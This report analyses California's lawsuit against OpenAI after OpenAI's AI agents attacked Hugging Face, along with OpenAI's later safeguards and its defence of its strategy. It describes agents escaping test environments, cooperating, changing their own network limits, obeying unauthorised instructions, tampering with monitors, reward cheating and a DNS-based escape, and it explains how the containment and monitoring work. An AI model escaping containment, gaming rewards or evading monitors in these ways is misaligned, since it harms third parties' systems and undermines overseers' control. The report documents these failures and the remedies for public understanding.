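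Intent is irrelevant to liability under any of this, unless the borrowed law requires it. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), which concerned unpaid overtime, the state's supreme court described liability under the Unfair Competition Law as strict. A judge may consider fairness to the company when choosing a remedy, but good faith does not defeat the claim. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, however, excuses a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. That may be one reason Bonta preferred the older, broader law.

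### Public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a way to deal with blocked roads and foul water. In California it covers anything that is harmful to health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property, if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial. It must also be unreasonable, meaning that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. A public official can ask a court to order the nuisance abated, meaning removed or made safe.

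Bonta argues, in Associated Press's summary, that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. At a press conference he warned that AI agents could hack into the power grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The California Attorney General's press release on the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

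The best-known modern precedent is *People v. ConAgra*, in which several California cities and counties sued companies whose businesses had decades earlier advertised lead paint for use inside homes. In 2017 an appeal court upheld most of the case against three of them but limited their responsibility to houses built before 1951. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The decision is relevant to two weak points in California's case against OpenAI.

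One question is whether OpenAI interfered with a right that belongs to the public. Everybody has a right not to be burgled, but a burglar who breaks into ten houses commits ten private wrongs, not a public nuisance. OpenAI can say the same about computers. The manufacturers in ConAgra argued that lead paint in private houses was a private matter. They lost because the court regarded a community's housing as a shared resource, like its water or electricity supply. California would presumably want a judge to view the internet the same way.

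This is why the state discusses other incidents at such length. The July attack had one main victim and exposed five customers' datasets. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several more cases from the complaint, including ones at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and at RubyGems, a public collection of ready-made code for the Ruby programming language. Agents also reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. An attack on a code collection fits the idea of a shared resource better than the July attack does, because thousands of programs may depend on the collection's code.

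The other weak point is knowledge. The ConAgra manufacturers were liable for promoting lead paint for indoor use while knowing the danger it would create. Proof that they should have known would not have been enough. But the court let the judge infer their knowledge from what doctors and the paint industry were saying about lead at the time.

By that standard, California has good evidence that OpenAI knew of the general danger. As the state points out, the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It was also running the test to find out how dangerous its models were. OpenAI's best reply is that knowing a model can hack is different from knowing that it will escape and attack a third party. That reply would have been strong before late May, but it was much weaker by the end of June, after OpenAI's staff had seen the warnings.

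The leaders responsible did not know, or did not grasp, what those employees had seen. That may not protect OpenAI, because California law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Nobody has settled whether this rule also covers what an AI model learns. A model is not an employee, and a judge may be reluctant to treat an agent's notes as the company's knowledge.

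California may not need to prove as much as the plaintiffs in ConAgra did. That case was about advertising a product that other people put on their walls, and the manufacturers' knowledge connected them to the harm. OpenAI ran the tests itself, on its own computers, so California could argue that an older rule fits better. Under that rule, courts have held people responsible for nuisances they caused through carelessness.

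Judges have also refused to extend nuisance law. In 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance claim by several local governments against makers of opioid painkillers, because the governments had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically improper prescriptions. OpenAI will probably argue that the state is likewise using a law about local hazards to regulate an industry. It can also argue that nothing is left to abate if its test environments are now secure. California replies that the danger continues because the company is building more capable models and has not disclosed all its past failures.

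### What a mistake would change

Whether Altman's word helps OpenAI depends on which kind of mistake the company can prove.

OpenAI's legal position changes little if the attack was an accident that nobody at the company wanted. California's complaint blames the company's own decisions and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". It doesn't claim that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. A state law in force since January also prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Lawmakers wrote this rule for plaintiffs who have suffered harm, so OpenAI might dispute how it applies to a suit by the state. The company could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

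An engineering error would help OpenAI's defence more. If OpenAI could show that it had reasonable grounds to think its test environment was sealed, because the flaw in Artifactory was unknown, it could answer the charge that it knew of the danger, and perhaps the charge of carelessness. This defence is good for the events of June but much weaker for those of 8 July, because by then OpenAI had already found and repaired one break-in.

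An error of judgment would hurt OpenAI because it is close to what California alleges. The company may already have admitted one by conceding in the August summary that it should have responded sooner.

None of these arguments helps OpenAI much against the claim that it misled the public. If its staff said that someone was always watching the agents, and sincerely believed it, the statement would still be likely to deceive customers, which is all the Unfair Competition Law requires. Their sincerity would matter only when the judge set the penalty.

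### Could the state use Altman's words?

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. California makes an exception for statements by the opposing party, including statements by anyone that party has authorised to speak for it on the subject. As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman almost certainly had that authority when he discussed the company on stage. Bonta's lawyers could therefore use his remark about "a complete mistake" as evidence against OpenAI, even though he is not a defendant.

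The state would first have to prove that Altman made the remark. Without a transcript or recording, that would require a witness who was in the room. If the state then introduced only those words, OpenAI could insist that the court hear the rest of the passage, which might show that Altman meant an accident and was not admitting fault.

The exception doesn't let OpenAI use its own chief executive's remark as proof that the attack was unintended. To prove that through him, OpenAI would need Altman to testify, and the state's lawyers could then ask him what the mistake was, who made it and when he learned of the warnings. He has not yet had to answer those questions in public.

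California also has a rule that protects some apologies, but it covers only expressions of sympathy to people hurt in an accident and to their families, so it does not apply to a remark to a business conference about a hacked company. Another rule prevents a plaintiff from using improvements made after an event to prove that the defendant had been at fault. That would limit the state's use of OpenAI's new safeguards as evidence, but the rule is about precautions and would not obviously exclude the company's statements about its own failings.

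The remark would probably carry little weight even if the judge admitted it. OpenAI's August publications identify decisions, dates and people, which the remark does not, and the company's lawyers and engineers presumably worded them more carefully. The admission that the incident "should never have occurred", read with the timeline of alerts, would be far more useful to the state's lawyers than Altman's two words at DealBook.

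### What OpenAI could have to pay

California mainly wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the practices and abate the nuisance. If the company broke such an order, a judge could punish it for contempt of court. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also lists the financial remedies: civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations.

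Restitution here means giving back what the defendant gained. Customers who paid for a product because of a misleading assurance might qualify. Hugging Face probably could not use it to recover what it spent on rebuilding computers and hiring forensic specialists, since OpenAI never received that money. Hugging Face would need to bring its own suit for damages.

An order to surrender profits can also cover money that did not come from the victims. A state law that took effect in 2024 allows the attorney general to ask for such an order in cases like this one. Tracing profits to the July tests would be difficult, because most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never sold.

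The total penalty depends on what the judge counts as one violation, since each violation carries a maximum of $2,500. Suppose the judge found both defendants liable for 80 loss-of-control incidents and counted each incident as one violation. Each defendant would owe at most 80 × $2,500, or $200,000, for a total of $400,000. If instead one misleading assurance had reached a million customers in California and the judge counted each customer as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $2.5 billion, for a total of $5 billion. Both counts are illustrative and don't come from the complaint.

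California courts have often used the second method, counting violations by the number of people a company misled or the number of misleading documents it distributed. When the state sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge found about 275,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum. An appeal court upheld most of the total in 2022, leaving a penalty of about $302 million. The claim that OpenAI misled people could therefore cost it far more than the claim that it let its agents escape.

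The maximum is $2,500, and a judge may set a much lower figure. The court must consider circumstances such as how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant owns. A mistake would help OpenAI more here than in any other part of the unfair competition claim. The company could argue it never intended any harm and published what it found. The state would answer that the misconduct went on for months and that OpenAI can afford a large fine. The constitution also forbids penalties grossly out of proportion to the wrong, so a figure in the billions would face a long appeal.

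### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded on the day of the suit. He said that since July the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". He cited a detailed technical report, an independent report that OpenAI had commissioned and published, notices to the affected organisations, stronger safeguards across its research systems, and a framework for finding and disclosing further cases. He said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards.

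Almost everything on the list happened after the attack, so it is relevant to whether a court needs to order changes and how large a penalty would be fair, but not to whether OpenAI broke the law in July. In the parts of his statement that news organisations printed, Pusateri did not address the allegation that OpenAI had misled the public about its tests.

The complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defence, because the state doesn't have to sue every offender at once. A court may still consider what other laboratories do when deciding whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. But if every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to deny that the attack was foreseeable.

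A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's formal response was due in mid-December at the earliest. Companies in its position often begin by arguing that the claims would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true. The nuisance claim is more likely to face this argument, because the court would have to apply an old rule to a new kind of case.

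### The restructuring agreement of 2025

Bonta already had an agreement with OpenAI about safety. In October 2025 he ended a long investigation of the company's plan to reorganise, after winning concessions. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists them as the proper use of charitable assets, a promise to stay in California and an assurance that "safety will be prioritized". According to Shopifreaks, the agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

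The lawsuit doesn't appear to rely on the agreement. California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of contract, and the complaint's introduction doesn't mention the agreement. Bonta may have judged that its terms were too general, or that they were poorly suited to an internal test of a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. He may also have wanted to avoid a debate about whether he should have approved the reorganisation.

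The promise to the attorney general could still come up at trial, because the state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and the promise would be a natural standard for judging that. If the committee reviewed the unreleased model before the July tests, its records would show what the company thought the risks were, and if it didn't, the state would want to know why.

### The LASST suit and other inquiries

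A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued over the attack before California did. It filed in the same court on 29 September, also against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and the agents it builds from entering computer systems without authorisation, but is not asking for damages. Hugging Face is not a party. CNBC, which Constantin cites, described the suit as apparently the first public case aimed at holding an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

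LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that OpenAI acted unlawfully by breaking the state's anti-hacking statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists the alleged violations: OpenAI got into Hugging Face's systems or caused something else to do so, took or used data there, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as a virus that interferes with a computer without its owner's permission.

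The group therefore has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which California may not have to do. It relies on the rule against blaming an autonomous AI, and on evidence that OpenAI had been warned. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The evidence from May and June partly supports this, since some employees knew that agents were misbehaving, but it doesn't show that anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. The rule about autonomous AI prevents OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as an excuse, but doesn't help prove that OpenAI knew about the attack.

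LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," a line that Lotz (2026) also highlights in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. This is not settled law, although employers do answer for much of what their employees and other agents do. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone's behalf, and software is neither. A court could treat AI agents the same way, or as tools, like a machine that a factory failed to guard. OpenAI might be liable either way, but if the court treated the agents as tools, it would look at the precautions the company took rather than the agents' reasoning.

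LASST also has to show that it has a right to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property. The group says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, ruling that diverted resources can count as a loss if the organisation was responding to a real threat to its mission and not just preparing a lawsuit. As an AI safety group that worked on the consequences of the attack, LASST may meet that test, but OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit", will probably contest it.

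California's suit appears to be the first by a US state over the July attack, according to the BBC, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. Other states have questioned OpenAI about the attack without suing over it, and by the end of September 15 attorneys general had jointly demanded more openness. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model in July. That is wrong about the prototype behind most of the break-in, though GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. At least eight states are also suing OpenAI, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users.

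## What has OpenAI changed since July?

OpenAI has rebuilt the computers it uses to train and test its most capable models, set up automated monitoring of almost all of those models' work, and twice stopped some of its training. The first repairs did not prevent a research model from getting limited internet access through a badly configured service on 20 September, two months after the company admitted its part in the July attack. Almost everything the public knows about the changes comes from OpenAI.

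### The first repairs

OpenAI first stopped its leading models in the research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time and let some resume under tighter controls. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had also deactivated and encrypted the prototype behind most of the break-in and restricted researchers' access to it.

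The August report contains a longer plan. OpenAI now requires risky code to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the real one. Two separate sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one at the edge of the cluster, so an agent that gets past the first should still face the second. In July, a single flaw in Artifactory was enough to let agents out. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a job from changing its own network limits, as agents did on 19 July, and tripwires, decoys that no legitimate program has reason to touch.

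In OpenAI's new monitoring system, small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the agent's notes and commands. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the staff are expected to pause the job if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

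The detectors matter because a model's notes can mislead. In research cited by Fortune (2026), some of it by Anthropic, models' written reasoning did not accurately reflect their goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to lie in their notes. A detector that reads internal activity doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it has to recognise the right patterns.

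OpenAI ran a small test of such monitoring after a separate case in which it suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks. It replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. The attempt did no damage, but the July attack also began with agents probing OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI may have rated its severity too low.

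OpenAI is also changing its training by expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward the agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Suppose in 100 attempts at an impossible task, nine agents report the problem, one cheats and 90 fail. If only the reports score 1, the average is 0.09. Each report then gets an adjustment of +0.91 and the cheat gets −0.09, whereas the old kind of grader would have rewarded only the cheat.

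It is hard to tell which tasks are broken, and even ExploitGym could only estimate how many of its tasks were impossible. A grader that accepts every claim that a task is broken would teach agents to give up on hard problems. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, such as the "GO" message that one agent obeyed in July.

In the last part of the plan, OpenAI promised clearer rules about when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Much of this was unfinished in August. Under the heading "Changes made", the company described several things it was still developing, including the tool for halting tests across the whole company and the protocol for deciding who is in charge.

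### The two-week pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and look for weak points by attacking them itself. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

The July attack was only one of the reasons for the changes. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next family of models, might reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking ability. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which defines the level as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The new barriers therefore have to contain models more capable than the ones that got out in July.

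The pause applied only to models meant for customers, whereas the model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release. Other work had stopped in July under the separate halt on risky research jobs, and a significant number of those jobs were still on hold in August. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two-week pause had begun, and that nobody yet knew whether the remedies would be enough.

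### The September escape

The agent that reached the internet on 20 September was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It connected through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address that computers use. A computer that can't open any websites may still be able to look up addresses. If the local server doesn't have an address, it forwards the request to the server responsible for that name, which may be anywhere in the world. A program can therefore put a message in the name it looks up and receive a message in the reply. The agent used DNS to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI.

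According to OpenAI's timings, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown that should have ended the run failed.

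Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took about twelve days to connect its agents with the attack. The response had improved less. Staff were supposed to pause the job within 30 minutes of an event like an escape to the internet unless they could show it was a false alarm, but they took far longer. They may have seen little urgency because asking a chatbot questions is much less serious than breaking into another company.

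The escape also casts doubt on the August repairs. OpenAI had described two independent layers of network isolation for risky jobs, but this agent got past whatever was in place. Perhaps both layers let address lookups through, or OpenAI had not finished installing them where the agent ran. OpenAI may also not have considered a search exercise risky. In August it still allowed some research jobs to fetch live web pages, case by case.

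OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it looked for the cause. It then blocked the route at two independent layers.

### A model held back

On 28 September, during that second pause, OpenAI disclosed that it was holding back a new model because its researchers had raised security concerns. Altman did not mention this at the company's developer conference the next day, according to *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026). He introduced an "always-on" agent called Dots, and the company released GPT-6.1 Sol. The pause applied to training and evaluation, so it did not prevent launches.

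Huamani, reporting for the Associated Press, does not name the withheld model. She writes both that OpenAI held off on releasing it and that it was "scrapped", so the company may have postponed it or dropped it for good. In either case, OpenAI changed its release decision because its researchers objected. In May and June, by contrast, tests continued even though employees had seen agents misbehaving.

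On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long relied on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any reinforcement learning run continues on a "frontier" model, the industry's term for the most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI is hard to assess as rigorously as an aircraft, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

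Such a document might have helped on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations. To support a claim that the test environment was secure, its author would have needed to ask what agents had been doing on Artifactory since May, and some colleagues knew. A careless author could still have written that the environment was secure, because OpenAI's staff believed it was.

### The November paper

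OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, the day Altman spoke at DealBook. It combines the earlier changes and divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move to wider use, and the reviewers assess both the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI says it may stop training or not release the model if the evidence is insufficient.

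According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it depends mainly on containment and monitoring in the research stage because it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier training now has no live internet connection. In addition to the sandboxes and virtual machines, a barrier separates the whole cluster from the internet. OpenAI monitors every frontier model in research. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it pages the security team and the job stops automatically.

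OpenAI continually tests this containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists what these agents found: ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Agents had done much the same things in July. It is better for OpenAI to discover these weaknesses in a deliberate test, but the findings mean that its engineers had again left openings its models could use.

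The halt is part of a system called Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 9 November. Control Room tracks research jobs in one place and can stop any job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It does this through the infrastructure that runs the models, so the stop works even if the researcher who wrote the job's program didn't include an off switch. The delay occurs because that infrastructure checks whether a job still has permission to run, but briefly stores the answer to save time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, the frontier research jobs also stop producing output.

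The speed is valuable. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from 11 July, the busiest day of the attack. At that average rate, agents would take about three actions in 35 seconds and about 800 in two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program orders the halt. Nobody gave the order after the alert on 27 June, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The automatic stop is meant to take that decision away from tired or doubtful staff, at least when a model reaches the internet, but its September predecessor failed.

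The reviews between stages would not have prevented the July attack either, because the prototype was still in research and OpenAI never planned to move it further. They matter more once staff start using a model, because it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI acknowledges that this access greatly changes the risk. Before letting staff use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow its reasoning, partly by replaying records of real coding work. OpenAI also adds the filters that its customers' models have, and generally requires employees using its coding agent to turn on the automatic reviewer that checks risky commands.

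At this stage OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment, which it does not trust alone in research. This is defensible, since the model has by then had more safety training and passed more tests. But a model that behaved well in the tests and badly afterwards would start with access that the July agents had to break in to get. In the cases OpenAI described in October, the agents that weakened its monitoring were doing ordinary work at the time.

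### The outside assessors

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will work inside the company as "embedded" assessors. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and METR measures what agents can do and how they misbehave. Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine what goes on inside a model. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), limits each assessor's access to a scope agreed with the company. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

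Two of the four had examined OpenAI's models before the July attack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and private information about how they monitored those models. The developers approved which non-public details METR could publish. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, dated 9 July. By then OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for a day, in a test that was not part of Apollo's work.

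An assessor who stays inside the company has a better chance of seeing such a test while it is running, but this depends on the agreed scope. The brief for the July investigation left out OpenAI's handling of the warnings. An embedded assessor with the same limit might read every trace and never learn that staff had let a run continue. OpenAI can reasonably redact stolen passwords or details of unpatched flaws, and it may need to delay a report while another company fixes its systems. Readers would have more reason to trust the reports if the assessors could state what OpenAI had removed and how long it had made them wait.

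On 2 November OpenAI also announced a partnership with Cathedral, a security firm whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences. Cathedral can find some that OpenAI's staff would miss, but it is OpenAI's partner, and its chief executive praised the company in the announcement.

### How the changes match the failures

| What went wrong in July | What OpenAI has done | Main doubt |
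|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Removed Artifactory, took frontier training offline, added layers of isolation | An agent got past the earlier repairs in September |
| Separate agents worked together | Cut back shared services, began training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | OpenAI's test agents found new ways to communicate |
| No monitors read the agents' notes | Extended monitoring to frontier training and evaluations | Notes can mislead, and agents have tampered with monitoring |
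| Staff saw an alert and let the test run | Set a 30-minute rule, built automatic stops and a central halt | Staff were slow and the automatic stop failed in September |
| Training rewarded cheating | Expanded graders that judge an agent's methods and reward stopping | Graders may not know which tasks are broken |
| Nobody put the warnings together | Began setting common rules for raising concerns and stopping runs | Outsiders have not seen the rules at work |

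OpenAI's least certain fix is for the habits that its models learned in training. It can lock away one prototype, but its other models were trained in similar ways, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack. Better graders should weaken the habits in later models, but they can't guarantee that a model will stop when it meets a new kind of obstacle. OpenAI's decision to rely on containment in research suggests that it agrees.

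OpenAI did not commit in its August plan to running future cyber evaluations with its products' standing instructions and harness, a promising remedy that had sharply reduced attacks on outside systems in its own experiments. It may fear that the instructions and harness would lower the models' scores and hide what an attacker could achieve. It could run each test with and without them and compare the results, keeping the tests without them on its most isolated machines.

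There is also no technical fix for employees misreading a warning. OpenAI can tell them to stop a job when in doubt, but every false alarm takes up researchers' time, and staff who see many of them will be tempted to wait. The company's records of how often and how quickly its teams stop jobs would be better evidence than the written rule. So far, OpenAI has published timings for only one case, from September.

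## How does OpenAI defend its strategy, and what do critics answer?

After July, OpenAI changed how it contains and monitors its models but kept its plan to build stronger ones. The company trains more capable models, releases them gradually, and adds safeguards as it learns what each model can do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people.

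Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were defending a similar plan long before the attack. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, resigned and complained that safety was coming second to new products. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* quotes their answer, that there was "no proven playbook" for building AI as capable as people and that "empirical understanding" could help guide the company. Since July Altman has defended the plan in interviews, at conferences and in the November essay, and his critics have answered most of his points.

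### Learning by building

The central argument, which Altman made in 2024 and again at DealBook, runs as follows:

1. More capable AI will bring great benefits.
2. Nobody can find all of a model's dangers without building it and trying it out.
3. Developers can find and fix those dangers before they do unacceptable harm.
4. Therefore developers should keep building and releasing more capable models in steps, adding safeguards as they learn.

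The July attack supports the second premise. OpenAI learned a lot from it about how agents cooperate, and Altman called it the company's biggest single wake-up call in an interview with Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But the attack counts against the third premise, because OpenAI staff had seen agents cooperating and escaping in May and June and did not fix the problem in time.

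A warning from current and former OpenAI employees also concerns the third premise. The California Attorney General quotes them as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", though the state's lawyers don't name the employees or the document in that passage. Hugging Face could recover from the July attack, and OpenAI could study what had gone wrong. But nobody could use the lessons of an accident that left people unable to stop an AI system. The employees' objection therefore holds even if such an accident is unlikely, as long as the chance is too high for a method that relies on correcting mistakes afterwards.

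OpenAI doesn't deny this danger. In July employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the "real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Its 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the most advanced work. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether "things are moving too fast", though he wasn't sure (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)).

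In response to the worry about irreversible accidents, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible case that people can control and monitor the model and that the model will follow their intentions. Developers would then have to show that the third premise is true of each new model before they build it. But less than two weeks later, OpenAI described full safety cases as something it could only aspire to. The strictness of Altman's condition therefore depends on what counts as "credible", which OpenAI decides itself for now.

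### Rivals and the race

At DealBook, Altman said of Anthropic's people that "they also don't really know what we're doing" (Katz). This helps explain his phrase about a race "in the fog of war". Each laboratory has to guess how far its rivals have got and how careful they are being, and may hurry because it guesses wrong. His argument is roughly this:

1. A laboratory that slows down alone falls behind those that don't.
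2. Laboratories that fear falling behind, and can't see what their rivals are doing, take less care.
3. Therefore laboratories should agree on common standards and slow down together when safety requires it.

Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs can each hurry or take care. If one hurries while the other takes care, the hurried lab scores 4 and the careful one scores 1. If both take care they score 3 each, and if both hurry they score 2 each. Each lab scores one point more by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 2 when they could have had 3. An agreement helps only if each lab can check on the other and the penalty for cheating is greater than the one point gained.

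In September Altman seemed to reject this reasoning. He told the Dreamforce audience that no company should make its safety depend on what rivals do (Constantin, 2026, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*). If that is right, OpenAI shouldn't need an agreement before it takes care. The two positions are consistent if he means that each laboratory must meet some minimum of safety whatever the others do, and needs an agreement only to go more slowly than that minimum requires. OpenAI can cite its September pause as some evidence that it acts this way. Altman and Brockman wrote in their November essay that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

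California blames the July attack on a culture within OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The race only partly excuses OpenAI. Monitoring takes computing power that a company in a hurry would like to use for training, but OpenAI could probably have monitored the July tests without falling far behind.

OpenAI's behaviour since then supports both sides. In early September Altman promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" in an interview with Axios (2026). About ten days later he backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down, but OpenAI released another model before the end of the month. However, it also stopped training twice and held back a model that worried its researchers. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (NPR, 2026) reported that OpenAI would also delay selling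 its shares to the public. A company interested only in growth would not have accepted all these delays, but they all came after the attack, and California is suing mainly over what happened before it.

The best inside evidence about the company's culture comes from three safety researchers it dismissed in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that staff had been free to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which supports OpenAI's side on the period before the attack. But they also wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. The three mention a leak to the news site The Information and deny being its source.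 As dismissed employees they have reason to criticise the company, so their praise for its earlier culture is the more persuasive part of the letter. Their warning is still serious, because OpenAI can't count on hearing about dangers if its researchers are afraid to report them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, thinks even a healthy culture would not be enough. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) objects that self-policing leaves release decisions to chief executives with "enormous financial conflicts of interest". He wants independent scientific panels to review releases, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines. Altman has moved part of the way towards this by calling for common standards, including in a speech to the UN Security Council in September. But the conflict of interest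 remains if each company judges its own compliance.

### Harm worth accepting

In October Altman explained to Politico why he would accept "bad things" short of catastrophe. He would not give up AI's benefits for a promise of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with it (Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*). In outline:

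1. People with access to capable AI will do far more good than harm.
2. Preventing all the harm would mean leaving AI in the hands of a few.
3. That would cost everybody else most of the benefits and give the few too much power.
4. Therefore the world should accept some harm, short of catastrophe, in return for wide access.

Much of what Altman has said about AI this year reflects a fear of concentrated power. In April, before the attack, he contrasted a future in which a few hold power with one in which many do (Altman (2026), in *Our principles*). In August he told the podcaster David Senra that "Society and the model will evolve together", meaning that social choices should steer AI (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026)). At Dreamforce he said the world was "right to be afraid" of AI companies that "could get too much power", including by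 pushing a worldview on people. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that spreading power widely is also safer, because more people can then help build defences.

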